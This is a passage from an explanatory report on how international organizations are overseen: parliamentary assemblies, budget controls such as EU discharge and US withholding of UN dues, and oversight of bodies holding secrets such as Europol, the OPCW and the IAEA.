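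The Assembly gave in and let Russia's delegation return the day before that election, by 118 votes to 62 with ten abstentions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe assembly authorises Russia's return*. Russia still had not given back Crimea. The Assembly also agreed not to deprive delegations of their main voting rights in future, as Gazeta's *Assembleia do Conselho da Europa autoriza volta da Rússia à organização* reported, but it kept the option of refusing a delegation's credentials altogether.

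Supporters of the compromise argued that if Russia left, its citizens could no longer take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, and many of them had nowhere else to go. Ukraine, the Baltic states and Britain opposed the compromise, and could point out that Russia had gained from withholding its dues. The Assembly approved Russia's credentials again despite later challenges. The last vote, on 26 January 2022, was 97 to 41 (Agence Europe, 2022), four weeks before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

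The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the day after the invasion began. On 15 March the Assembly called for Russia's expulsion with no votes against, Russia announced that it was leaving, and the Committee expelled it the next day. Governments took the decisive steps, and the Assembly lost its leverage over Russia when it lost the Russian delegation. It still passes resolutions. Around the start of October 2026 it refused to recognise Russian elections in occupied parts of Ukraine and criticised Russia for ignoring the European Court's judgments, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *PACE does not recognize illegal Russian elections in occupied territories*.

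The Assembly has been firmer with smaller states. In January 2024 Schwabe challenged Azerbaijan's delegation over political prisoners, the displacement of people from Nagorno-Karabakh and the government's failure, at least three times in 2023, to let rapporteurs visit (Armenpress' *Azerbaijan’s delegation challenged at opening of PACE session*, 2024). The Assembly refused to ratify the delegation's credentials by 76 votes to ten, with four abstentions, a total of 90 votes in a body of 306 (Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe refuses to ratify credentials*). Azerbaijan remained a member of the Council of Europe and kept its seat in the Committee of Ministers.

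A year later, members challenged Georgia's delegation, which came from a parliament that the opposition was boycotting. The Assembly approved the delegation with conditions, and the Georgians walked out. Exclusion may deter a government that values its seat, but one that no longer cares about the Assembly loses little. Exclusion also takes away a place for the country's opposition and citizens to be heard.

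### How other assemblies compare

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly also consists of national parliamentarians, but NATO's founding treaty does not mention it. Its members debate defence policy, visit military bases and question NATO's Secretary General, who replies to their recommendations. They cannot vote on NATO's budget and have no right to read its classified decisions, including the one Marty asked for.

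The Pan-African Parliament, an African Union body based in South Africa, has five members from each participating national parliament. It began work in 2004 with advisory powers, which its founders expected to grow. In 2014 African leaders adopted a protocol that would let it draft model laws, but the protocol needs 28 ratifications to take effect, and a decade later it still had far fewer.

The European Parliament also began as a mostly advisory body whose members came from national parliaments. EU citizens have elected it directly since 1979, and it has gradually gained real power. It must agree to most EU laws and to the annual budget, it elects the president of the European Commission, and it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. It also decides each year whether to approve how the Commission spent its money, a power known as discharge. In 1999 the whole Commission resigned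 because it expected to lose a vote of censure after a critical report by experts whom the Parliament had helped to appoint.

| | Council of Europe's Assembly | NATO Parliamentary Assembly | Pan-African Parliament | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Groups of its members | Its own committees | Its members or other African Union bodies | Its members; a quarter can request a committee of inquiry |
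| What information can it obtain? | What governments and sources choose to give | Mainly briefings and public documents | What officials choose to give | EU documents, with limits on secret ones |
| What can it impose? | Refusal of credentials; otherwise nothing binding on states | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Changes to laws and budgets; dismissal of the Commission |
| How long does it take? | Seven months for Marty's first report; often longer | Usually up to a year for a report | No fixed time | Up to 18 months for a committee of inquiry |
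| Who can overrule or abolish it? | Governments can ignore it; abolition would require a change to the Statute | The national parliaments that belong to it | African Union member states | Only EU states, by changing the treaties |

These powers help the Parliament a great deal in its dealings with the Commission, but they helped it little with the secret prisons. Its own inquiry into the CIA in 2006 and 2007 met many of the same refusals as Marty, because intelligence services answer to national governments, not the EU. Power also does not protect an assembly from corruption. In December 2022 Belgian police arrested a vice-president of the European Parliament in an investigation into alleged payments from Qatar, which she denies taking.

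Most assemblies remain much weaker than the European Parliament. *The rise of international parliamentary institutions* (Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues, 2019) compares international organizations with and without parliamentary bodies and concludes that governments create such bodies mainly to make an organization look democratic, while taking care not to let them constrain it. Organizations with broad political purposes are more likely to want this legitimacy than technical ones. If this explanation is right, an assembly's weakness usually reflects what its founders wanted, and time alone will not correct it.

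An assembly can gain more power than its founders intended, as the European Parliament did, but that parliament had the rare advantage of belonging to an organization that makes binding law and has its own budget. Where members have no power over laws or budgets, their seats in national parliaments matter more. While Marty was still investigating, a German parliamentary committee of inquiry with stronger legal powers than his was pursuing the El-Masri case. But national parliamentarians have voters and committees at home to attend to, and few can spend 19 months on an investigation abroad.

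## Control through the budget

Few international parliamentary assemblies can touch the budget of the organization they watch. Member states can, and they use money to control an organization in four ways:

- **Approving the budget.** The governing body votes on what the secretariat may spend over the next year or two.
- **Approving past spending.** Auditors check the accounts, and a political body then decides whether to accept them. The European Parliament's discharge is the best-known example.
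- **Earmarking.** A donor gives money voluntarily but restricts it to a particular purpose, usually on conditions.
- **Withholding.** A state refuses to pay some or all of its dues.

Approving a budget or past spending takes a collective decision, but a single government can earmark or withhold money. This makes earmarking and withholding quicker to use and easier to abuse.

| | Approving the budget | EU discharge | Earmarking | Withholding |
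|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | The governing body | The European Parliament, every year | Any voluntary donor | Any member state, though few pay enough to matter |
| What information can it obtain? | Mostly the secretariat's own proposals | Auditors' reports and answers to questions | Whatever the funding agreement allows | None by itself |
| What can it impose? | A smaller budget, or no new one | Publicity and a duty to respond | Conditions, or a freeze on payments | A shortage of cash |
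| How long does it take? | One or two years per cycle | Over a year after the spending | As long as the negotiations last | Months or years |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | Member states, by changing the treaty | EU states, by changing the treaties | The organization can refuse the money | Nobody can force payment, but a state too far behind can lose its vote |

### How the EU approves past spending

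Parliament votes on discharge two years after the budget year, so in 2026 it voted on the budget for 2024. The European Parliament's *Budgetary control* sets out the procedure:

1. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reports on whether the year's accounts are reliable and the payments behind them were legal.
2. Parliament's Committee on Budgetary Control studies this report, the institutions' own reports on their work and their answers to Parliament's questions.
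3. The Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, gives Parliament its recommendation on the Commission.
4. The committee drafts a decision, with comments on how the institution managed its money.
5. The whole Parliament votes, usually by mid-May. Discharge needs a simple majority.
6. If Parliament is not satisfied, it can postpone the decision until October, and the committee examines the documents again. The second vote closes the procedure whatever the result, according to EU Monitor's *Discharge procedure (DEC)*.

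A refusal has a modest legal effect. The institution must promptly address Parliament's objections, but the refusal does not recover any money or remove anyone from office. To dismiss the Commission, Parliament must hold a separate vote of censure.

In practice, a refusal to grant discharge works if the institution fears what the European Parliament might do next. Parliament's refusal in 1998 led to an expert inquiry into fraud and nepotism, which led the Commission to resign the following year. Parliament has also refused discharge to EU agencies, including Frontex in October 2022 (Changeur, 2022, *European Parliament rejects discharge for Frontex’s 2020 budget implementation*).

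Postponing discharge can be enough to make an agency change its practices. In April 2025 Parliament postponed discharge for the EU's asylum agency after an investigation by the EU's anti-fraud office. By October the agency had stopped appointing interim managers and changed how it evaluated staff. Parliament then granted discharge, although it still had some concerns.

### Sixteen refusals to the Council

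The European Parliament has refused discharge to the Council of the EU (not to be confused with the Council of Europe) for every budget since 2009. The refusal for 2022 was the 14th in a row, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament refuses to grant EU Council discharge for 2022 spending* (2024), so the refusal for 2024 was the 16th. That refusal passed by 432 votes to 160, with 65 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024*.

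Parliament refuses because the Council will not cooperate with the procedure. According to Greens/EFA, a group in Parliament that opposes the Council on this, the Council relies on a "gentleman's agreement" from the 1970s under which governments leave Parliament's budget alone and Parliament leaves the Council's alone. The group argues that the agreement could cover only planned budgets, not how an institution spent its money.

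The Council's position also has some support in the treaties, which mention discharge only for the Commission. Parliament votes separately on the other institutions as a matter of practice. The Commission supports that practice, according to a European Parliament resolution (2024).

The refusals have had little effect on the Council. Parliament cannot dismiss the Council's ministers or Secretary-General, and the Council has already spent the money. Parliament could try to cut the Council's next budget, but the two share power over the EU budget, so the Council could retaliate. In its latest resolution, Parliament asked for new talks. It also asked the Commission and the Council's own legal service for a legal opinion on how to hold the Council to account under the existing treaties.

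### How the US Congress obtained an oversight office

In the early 1990s the United States paid 25 percent of the UN's regular budget and more than 30 percent of its peacekeeping costs. Congress had already used US dues as leverage in 1985, when it passed a law to cut them by a fifth unless the largest payers gained more influence over the budget. The next year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which gave a single country something close to a veto.

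In October 1993 Congress withheld 10 percent of US dues to the UN's regular budget until the UN had an independent office similar to those of the inspectors general who audit and investigate US government departments. The US ambassador, Madeleine Albright, proposed such an office in November, and the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) on 29 July 1994. The following month, according to Global Policy Forum, Congress withheld 20 percent of its $287.3 million for the regular budget, and half of the peacekeeping money, until the UN appointed an inspector general.

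The UN had its new office, OIOS, nine months after Congress first set the condition. Withholding funds suited this demand because it was specific, the UN could meet it without changing its Charter, and the US Secretary of State could easily check whether it had. But Congress could not control how well the office would work. The General Assembly placed it under the Secretary-General's authority, and OIOS auditors later missed most of the Oil-for-Food fraud.

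### The Helms-Biden bargain

The United States also fell behind because it disputed its share. In 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25 percent of the peacekeeping budget, according to the State Department's inspector general. The UN kept charging about 30 percent, so the debt grew with every mission. To keep operating, the UN borrowed from its peacekeeping accounts and was late in repaying the countries that had supplied troops. Those countries, many of them poor, were in effect lending money to cover the US debt.

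The arrears also damaged the US position. In 1996 the United States lost its seat on the committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets. Under the UN Charter, a country that owes two full years of dues can lose its vote in the Assembly. The United States was on course to owe about $1.43 billion by January 2000, above the level of about $1.28 billion at which it could lose its vote, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *US Arrears to the UN*.

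In 1999 Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat, got a compromise through Congress. The United States would settle $926 million of the $1.8 billion the UN said it was owed, according to TIME's *Dunning the U.S.* The $926 million included $107 million that the UN owed the United States, which Congress agreed to write off.

The money came with about two dozen conditions. To release the first $100 million, the president had to certify, among other things, that the UN had not taxed Americans or taken over US land. The later conditions were much harder to meet because other countries had to agree to pay more. Congress wanted the US share of the regular budget to fall to 22 percent and its share of peacekeeping to 25 percent. In December 2000 the General Assembly agreed to 22 percent for the regular budget, but lowered the peacekeeping share only to about 28 percent at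 first and later to about 26.5 percent.

The bargain got the UN a large payment and protected the US vote, but it did not settle the debt. Biden told a 2001 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 107-15*) that the two sides had not agreed on the size of its debt. At the end of 2005 the United States still owed $1.1 billion, three quarters of it for peacekeeping.

In 1993 Congress used the threat to demand better oversight, which could benefit every member. When it used the same threat in 1999, its most valuable demand was a discount for the United States, which the other members had to pay for.

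### Donors that do their own oversight

Earmarked contributions are voluntary, so states can attach conditions to them without falling into arrears. These contributions grew by 70 percent between 2013 and 2023 and now provide 60 percent of the UN system's revenue, according to Miranda Hita's *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (2025). Miranda Hita, an inspector at the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, studied 28 organizations and sent questionnaires to 24 government donors.

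He found seven kinds of request: audits, evaluations, information about investigations, risk registers, monitoring of programmes, extra financial reports, and reviews of an organization's entire management system. Almost 60 percent of the organizations said they lacked the capacity to respond. Some also objected on principle. Under the UN's "single audit principle", only the external auditors appointed by an organization's governing body may audit it, but donors and organizations disagree about which checks this rules out.

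Donors have good reason to ask for more than the accounts, because UNOPS kept receiving clean audit opinions while it lost $58.8 million. Some organizations told Miranda Hita that donors had helped them by setting clear minimum standards for environmental safeguards and data privacy.

Donors' demands about investigations are more troubling. Some donors want to hear about suspected misconduct before an investigation has begun, and some agreements let them freeze funding at that point. A freeze protects the donor's money but gives managers a reason to keep suspicions quiet. Donors also increasingly want their own staff to join UN investigations, and witnesses who trusted the UN with their identity may not want a foreign government to know it.

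Political conditions can also look like financial controls. *Strengthening Oversight of U.S. Voluntary Contributions to the United Nations* (2026), by the inspector general for the US aid agency (USAID OIG), discusses screening UN staff for ties to US-designated terrorist groups. Keeping money from terrorists is a legitimate aim, but such screening would give one member a say in whom an international organization may employ.

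Other members may never find out about such conditions. Miranda Hita found no organization that appeared to have a system for telling its governing body about the most significant conditions management had accepted. He recommended that organizations report these regularly by the end of 2027. He also wanted clear rules on what investigators may share with donors, to protect witnesses, whistleblowers and people who may turn out to be innocent.

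### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 international organizations, and it was still reviewing others, according to the State Department's Office of Inspector General. Threatening to leave may win concessions, but a state that has left can no longer vote or withhold dues.

The United States remained in the UN itself but fell far behind on its dues. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had warned of "imminent financial collapse". On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

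A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If the UN had a budget of $100 million but collected and spent only $80 million, the rule treated the other $20 million as unspent and credited it to member states, including those that had not paid. The UN was therefore giving back money it had never received. On 30 June the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it has. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, about 13 percent of the budget for 2026.

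The United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget in September and another $102 million for peacekeeping, but still owed more than $4 billion, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). One member state accounted for over 90 percent of the regular budget's arrears. The UN has cut 3,116 posts from the regular budget, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

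Few other countries could cause a crisis like this. India, the world's most populous country, paid $35.18 million in February 2026, about 1 percent of the regular budget. Withholding that sum would hardly have affected the UN. By the end of September, 141 countries had paid in full, but this gave them no extra influence.

Withholding contributions is also an imprecise way to punish a secretariat, because it reduces funding for the secretariat's overseers too. Hiring restrictions have left the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) short of investigators, even though the US Congress once withheld money to get the office created.

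### WIPO, an organization that lives on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs international systems for registering patents and trademarks. It expects income of 945 million Swiss francs in 2026 and 2027, about 96 percent of it from fees, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. No member state can leave it short of money by withholding dues. But member states approve its budget, and in 2007 a minority of them used that power against WIPO's head, Kamil Idris.

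A confidential internal audit report had questioned changes to Idris's recorded date of birth. The United States and other developed countries wanted him to answer the allegations or resign, while African countries wanted a slower process. When the African group put the new budget to a vote, 64 states voted for it and 44 against, which was eight votes short of the required two thirds (New, 2007, *WIPO Assembly Ends In Deadlock Over Budget, Director General*). Another 27 states could not vote because they were behind on their dues, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007).

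WIPO could stay open without a new budget because its founding convention continues the previous one until members adopt another, and fees kept coming in. But the old budget was about 100 million francs smaller than the proposed one and left out new programmes for developing countries. Idris's supporters wanted those programmes, and keeping him in office now meant going without them. The cable, which gives only the American side, shows that US diplomats were counting on this.

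Developed countries had also proposed cutting patent fees by up to 15 percent. WIPO had a large surplus, but many developing countries suspected that the real aim was to shrink its budget, according to Third World Network. An organization funded by fees is still vulnerable to pressure from its members if they set the fees.

In November 2007 Idris agreed to let members choose his successor early, and he left about 14 months before his term was due to end. Members adopted the budget and a 5 percent cut in patent fees on 31 March 2008. WIPO's *General Report* (2008) calls his decision voluntary, but it also records the developed countries' statement that his commitment to a smooth transition allowed them to approve the budget. The developed countries had secured his early departure within two months of blocking the budget, without a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

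Withholding money achieved much less at WIPO. In 2015 the United States cut its contribution by 15 percent, or only $375,000, over the treatment of whistleblowers, according to Fox News' *Patent scandal US outmaneuvered on UN agency investigation*. Idris's successor, Francis Gurry, was then facing allegations of misconduct. Members closed that case in October 2016 and turned to writing better rules for whistleblowers and for investigations of top officials, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Gurry Off The Hook Investigation Ends WIPO Says* (2016).

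Even the power to block a budget requires allies. According to Izquierdo, the United States wanted to remove all references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals during talks on the 2026–27 budget, but most countries disagreed and the references stayed.

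## Overseeing bodies that hold secrets

Member states can cut the budget of an organization that has misbehaved, but only if they find out what it did. Finding out is hardest when the organization handles police files, weapons declarations or intelligence, because an overseer may need a foreign government's permission to read a report.

### Why secrets are harder to oversee internationally

A national government owns most of the secrets it keeps from its parliament. The parliament can pass a law that gives a committee access to them, and a judge can often order officials to produce a file. Most of the secret information an international organization holds still belongs to the states that shared it, and those states can attach conditions.

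The most important condition is originator control, the rule that recipients may pass on classified information only with the consent of whoever supplied it. The rule also covers new documents that contain the information. If an analyst writes a report using intelligence from ten countries, each country can prevent an overseer from reading at least part of it. This kind of secrecy led NATO to refuse to show Dick Marty its decisions of October 2001. The UN's sanctions Ombudsperson depends on similar permissions.

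States have good reasons to insist on originator control. A document about a planned bombing may reveal which member of the group is an informant, and a government that expected an international body to circulate the document would probably not share it. But a state can also use the rule to hide a mistake, and an overseer who is not allowed to see the document cannot tell whether the state is protecting a source or itself.

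Overseers usually need a security clearance. International organizations rarely have the means to investigate a candidate's finances, family and foreign contacts, so they rely on the candidate's own government to do it. That government can take months or refuse, which gives it some influence over who oversees an organization it belongs to.

### A European report that the Ombudsman could not read

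Since 2010 the EU has sent the US Treasury data on international bank transfers under an agreement on tracking terrorist finance. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each US request meets the agreement's conditions but never sees the data sent, according to the European Ombudsman.

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of representatives of national data protection authorities, audited these checks in November 2011. It gave the European Parliament a summary but not the full report. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the Parliament, asked for the report, and Europol refused in August 2012. In June 2013 she complained to the Ombudsman.

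Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, had a legal right to inspect the report, and she and her staff had a legal duty to keep it confidential. Europol agreed to the security arrangements. But the European Commission and the United States had negotiated "technical modalities" that prohibited Europol from sharing any information from the US Treasury without its written consent. Europol asked for consent, and the United States refused.

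According to the US explanation quoted in the European Ombudsman's decision, the supervisory body had written a classified report without US knowledge and then circulated a summary without permission, so the Americans did not want the information to spread any further. O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, met the US ambassador, who did not change his position, and she closed the case on 2 September 2014. She could not say whether Europol had been right to withhold the report, because she had not seen it.

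In 't Veld told EUobserver that the report contained no intelligence or operational information. If so, the United States was using originator control to keep secret an audit of European officials by European regulators. O'Reilly was more troubled by how the veto had come about, because neither the Parliament nor the Council of the EU had approved the modalities. This meant that the Commission had in effect agreed with a foreign government to set aside the Ombudsman's powers. She suggested that future agreements guarantee access for EU overseers.

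The Parliament had earlier used its consent as leverage, rejecting the first version of the agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. The second version added Europol's checks and allowed the Commission to appoint someone to monitor searches inside the US Treasury. An assembly can extract such terms before it approves an agreement, but it has far less influence once data transfers begin.

### How legislators undid an order to Europol

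The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU bodies handle personal data and can give them binding orders. Europol may normally hold data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. When a national police force sends it the contents of a seized server, Europol has to work out who belongs in which category, but for years it kept huge datasets without doing so.

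In 2019, Europol's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned the agency's deputy directors that a computer network built for forensic work was processing about 99 percent of Europol's data, according to *Europol betreibt mutmaßlich illegale Datenanalyseplattformen*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Europol's director informed the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that April. Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues reported in 2026, in *‘They protect the law while breaking it’*, that the network by then held at least two petabytes, almost 420 times as much as the agency's main database. Former officials told them that Europol had concealed the system from the EDPS until 2019, which Europol denies.

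The EDPS opened an inquiry and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol took some measures but did not fully comply, according to the EDPS (2022). On 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to do the following, as eucrim's *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* explains:

- categorise new data within six months of receiving it, and erase whatever it had not categorised by then;
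- categorise the data it already held within 12 months;
- use uncategorised data only for the work of categorising it;
- report on its progress every three months.

The order lasted less than six months in its original form. In June 2022 the Parliament and the Council amended Europol's regulation to give the agency up to 18 months to categorise data, or three years with extensions. Two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, also let Europol keep using data it already held for current criminal investigations, under certain conditions. Agence Europe reported that member states regarded the data as crucial to those investigations.

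The EDPS sued the Parliament and the Council that September, in case T-578/22. It argued that the two articles undermined its independence by retroactively legalising what Europol had done and in practice annulling the order (eucrim, *General Court*). The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 without considering this argument. It held that the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation (Court of Justice of the EU, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)*, 2023).

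On appeal, the court's adviser, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, concluded in May 2025 that the EDPS did have a right to sue (Riehle, *AG*). The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026. The treaties allow the Parliament, the Council and the Commission to challenge EU laws without showing that the laws affect them. The EDPS is not an EU institution in that sense, so it must show, as a company must, that a law directly and individually affects its legal position (ABC Color, *Tribunal de Justicia de la UE rechaza recurso contra la reforma*, 2026). The judges found no such effect because the articles left its duties and rights unchanged (Europa Press, *El supervisor europeo de protección de datos pierde recurso contra las reglas*).

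Alexandersson (2026) pointed out in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical commentary on the judgment, that after almost five years no court had decided whether the transitional articles were lawful. Member states can also challenge an EU law without showing that it affects them, but their police forces had supplied the data and wanted to use it. People whose data Europol holds could try to challenge the articles, if they knew Europol held it.

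Elected legislators are entitled to change the law, including when they think a regulator has made police work too difficult, and an overseer that could stop them would have too much power. But the EU's legislators changed the rules for data Europol had collected unlawfully, and did so before the deadline for deleting it. An agency with powerful supporters may conclude that it can wait for a more permissive law instead of complying with the current one.

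The EDPS also lacks moderate sanctions. Its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, told members of the Parliament in 2026 that he could only admonish Europol or order it to stop processing data, a step that might endanger security, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over shadow IT*.

The Commission proposed another Europol regulation on 24 June 2026. The EDPS warned that it would let the agency keep, for an unspecified period, data on large numbers of people with no established link to crime, according to The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul*.

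### Europol's joint scrutiny group

The EU treaties require the European Parliament and national parliaments to scrutinise Europol together. They do this through a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, which first met in October 2017. Each national parliament can send up to four members and the European Parliament up to 16. The group normally meets twice a year, once in Brussels and once in the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency.

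The group can summon Europol's director and the chair of its management board to answer questions, and it hears from the EDPS at least once a year. Europol consults it on long-term plans and sends it threat assessments and annual reports. The group can ask for other documents, but confidentiality rules still apply. It can publish conclusions but cannot change Europol's budget, dismiss its director or stop an operation.

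At a meeting of the group in November 2026, Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member, asked Europol's fundamental rights officer whether he had enough resources and power to assess new software before the agency introduced it. The officer answered that Europol consulted him even before developing or buying such tools, but admitted that it still had no framework for assessing their effect on fundamental rights, according to Fakti.bg's *Vigenin*. The group obtained this useful admission because Vigenin knew what to ask. Members would find it much harder to ask about a computer network that nobody had mentioned. The group had existed for well over a year when Drewer raised the alarm from inside Europol.

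### How the chemical weapons organization protects secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs to enter chemical plants without giving away their owners' trade secrets or helping anyone make a weapon. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how it does this. States mark the sensitivity of the information they supply, and OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work. During an inspection, a country can cover equipment or shut down computers that have nothing to do with the inspectors' task, but it must help them establish that it is complying with the treaty.

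OPCW member states receive one another's declarations and general reports on the inspections, and must protect them. If an employee reveals a secret, the Director-General investigates and can punish the employee and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff.

The Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members come from the five regional groups of states, deals with breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. If a country claimed that inspectors had leaked the design of a production process to a competitor, the Commission would examine the dispute and try to settle it. It has had little or nothing to do, perhaps because the OPCW has protected industrial secrets well. It is the wrong place to complain that the OPCW is hiding too much, since it exists to protect confidential information and individual inspectors cannot bring it a case.

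### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in an alleged chemical attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

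Two inspectors disputed the findings, and documents setting out their objections leaked in 2019.

- **Ian Henderson**, an engineer, had studied two gas cylinders found at the site. He concluded that someone had more likely placed them there by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. That would suggest that the attack was staged.
- **Brendan Whelan**, a chemist, had protested in June 2018 that an edited draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. He said that samples contained only traces of the relevant chlorine compounds, and that the draft left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine.

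Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that managers had excluded most of the team that went to Douma from working on the final report. He and Whelan wanted the OPCW to let its scientists debate the evidence openly.

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, replied the following month, after outside investigators had looked into the leaks. He said both men had deliberately breached confidentiality. According to him, Henderson was not a member of the mission and had only assisted it, and Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before it did most of the analysis. The mission had also consulted engineers in three countries, whose calculations supported the theory that the cylinders had fallen from above. Arias said the men were not whistleblowers and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

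The OPCW's separate Investigation and Identification Team, which does have a mandate to name those responsible, reported in January 2023 that it had reasonable grounds to believe at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It also examined the theory that someone had staged the attack and found that the evidence did not support it. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

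The 2023 report answers Henderson much better than the leak inquiry did, because it tested his theory against further evidence. The leak inquiry mainly established who had broken the rules, which doesn't show whether Henderson was right about the cylinders. But the second team also belonged to the OPCW, and outsiders could not fully repeat its work because witnesses needed protection and some of the data was confidential. Nobody outside the organization had both the authority to see everything and a reputation for independence that both sides accepted. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW head whom member states had dismissed in 2002, to speak to the Security Council in support of the dissenters, but the Council voted not to hear him.

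### What states see of nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, involve measuring uranium and plutonium, reviewing camera footage and analysing dust from surfaces. The standard agreement between the IAEA and a country forbids the agency to pass on what it learns from them, with two main exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. It may also publish summaries of nuclear material if the Board and the countries concerned agree.

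Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see conclusions and selected evidence, but not the inspectors' files. Each year the IAEA gives its Board of Governors a restricted report on safeguards in every country and publishes a short statement of its findings. A country learns the results of inspections on its own territory but has no right to see measurements from a neighbour's reactor. In difficult cases such as Iran, the Board receives much more detailed reports. These are also restricted, but journalists often obtain them within hours.

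Countries can also refuse individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes to send. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The treaty allowed this, but the withdrawal left the agency with less expertise.

Some of the IAEA's evidence comes from national intelligence services, which keep originator control over it. In 2008 the agency asked Iran to explain documents that appeared to describe work on a nuclear weapon, but the countries that supplied many of them had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but an innocent country would also have struggled to respond to documents it could not examine properly.

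Inspectors who report only their conclusions have had mixed results. In the 1980s the IAEA was allowed to check only the nuclear material Iraq declared, and it repeatedly found that material in order while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited. In 1992 the agency's samples from North Korea showed that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the United States let the agency's Board see satellite photographs of suspected waste sites. The Board demanded access and later referred the case to the Security Council. In March 2003 the agency showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged, about a month after the United States handed them over.

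| | EDPS, over Europol | Europol's scrutiny group | OPCW Confidentiality Commission | IAEA Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | People who complain, or the EDPS itself | Its members | A member state or the OPCW | Its members or the agency's head |
| What information can it obtain? | Europol's data, files and premises | Reports and answers, within confidentiality rules | Mainly what the parties provide | The secretariat's reports and selected evidence |
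| What can it impose? | Admonishments and binding orders | Nothing binding | Proposals for a settlement | Instructions to the agency, or referral of a country to the Security Council |
| How long does it take? | Almost three years from Europol's disclosure to the 2022 order | Two regular meetings a year | Too few cases to judge | Several meetings a year; disputes can last decades |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | EU legislators can change the rules; courts can annul its orders | EU legislators can change its powers, but the treaties require joint scrutiny | The OPCW's member states | Member states, by amending the agency's Statute |

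### Cleared committees and reading rooms

Many parliaments let a small committee see secrets on behalf of the rest. The US Senate's intelligence committee used this access to produce its report on CIA detention. What these committees can find depends on the terms of their access. In 2007, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in secret transfers of prisoners. In 2018, after seeing many more documents, it identified 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to allies although they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. It then ended the inquiry because the government would not let it question the officers involved.

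Each of these committees oversees only its own country's intelligence services, so it can review only one side of an international exchange. Starting in 2015, overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland tried to address this by each investigating how their own services shared data on foreign fighters. They could compare methods, but secrecy laws barred them from sharing their classified findings with one another. In 2018 they jointly asked for those restrictions to be relaxed.

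The European Parliament has limited access to classified documents. Under a 2002 agreement with the Council of the EU, the chair of Parliament's foreign affairs committee and four other members can consult highly classified documents on security and defence. A 2014 agreement covers most other subjects. Members read the more sensitive documents in a secure room, without making copies, and need a security clearance for the higher classifications. If a document came from a country outside the EU, that country must consent before members can see it.

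Members can use what they learn in a reading room to decide how to vote, but for little else. In January 2021 members of the Parliament had less than an hour to read the EU's vaccine contract with CureVac, a German company. The contract was commercially confidential, not classified, and the Commission had blacked out important passages. A member who found a bad clause could not quote it in public or show it to a lawyer who specialised in such contracts. Reading rooms work better when members can bring cleared experts and return as often as they need.

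### Special advocates and resident monitors

A special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who represents someone's interests in the secret part of a court case. Britain introduced them in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how the country deported people on secret evidence. The advocate can read that evidence and challenge it before the judge, but after reading it usually needs permission to discuss the case with the person. An advocate who reads that the person met a terrorist on 4 May may therefore be unable to ask where the person was that day.

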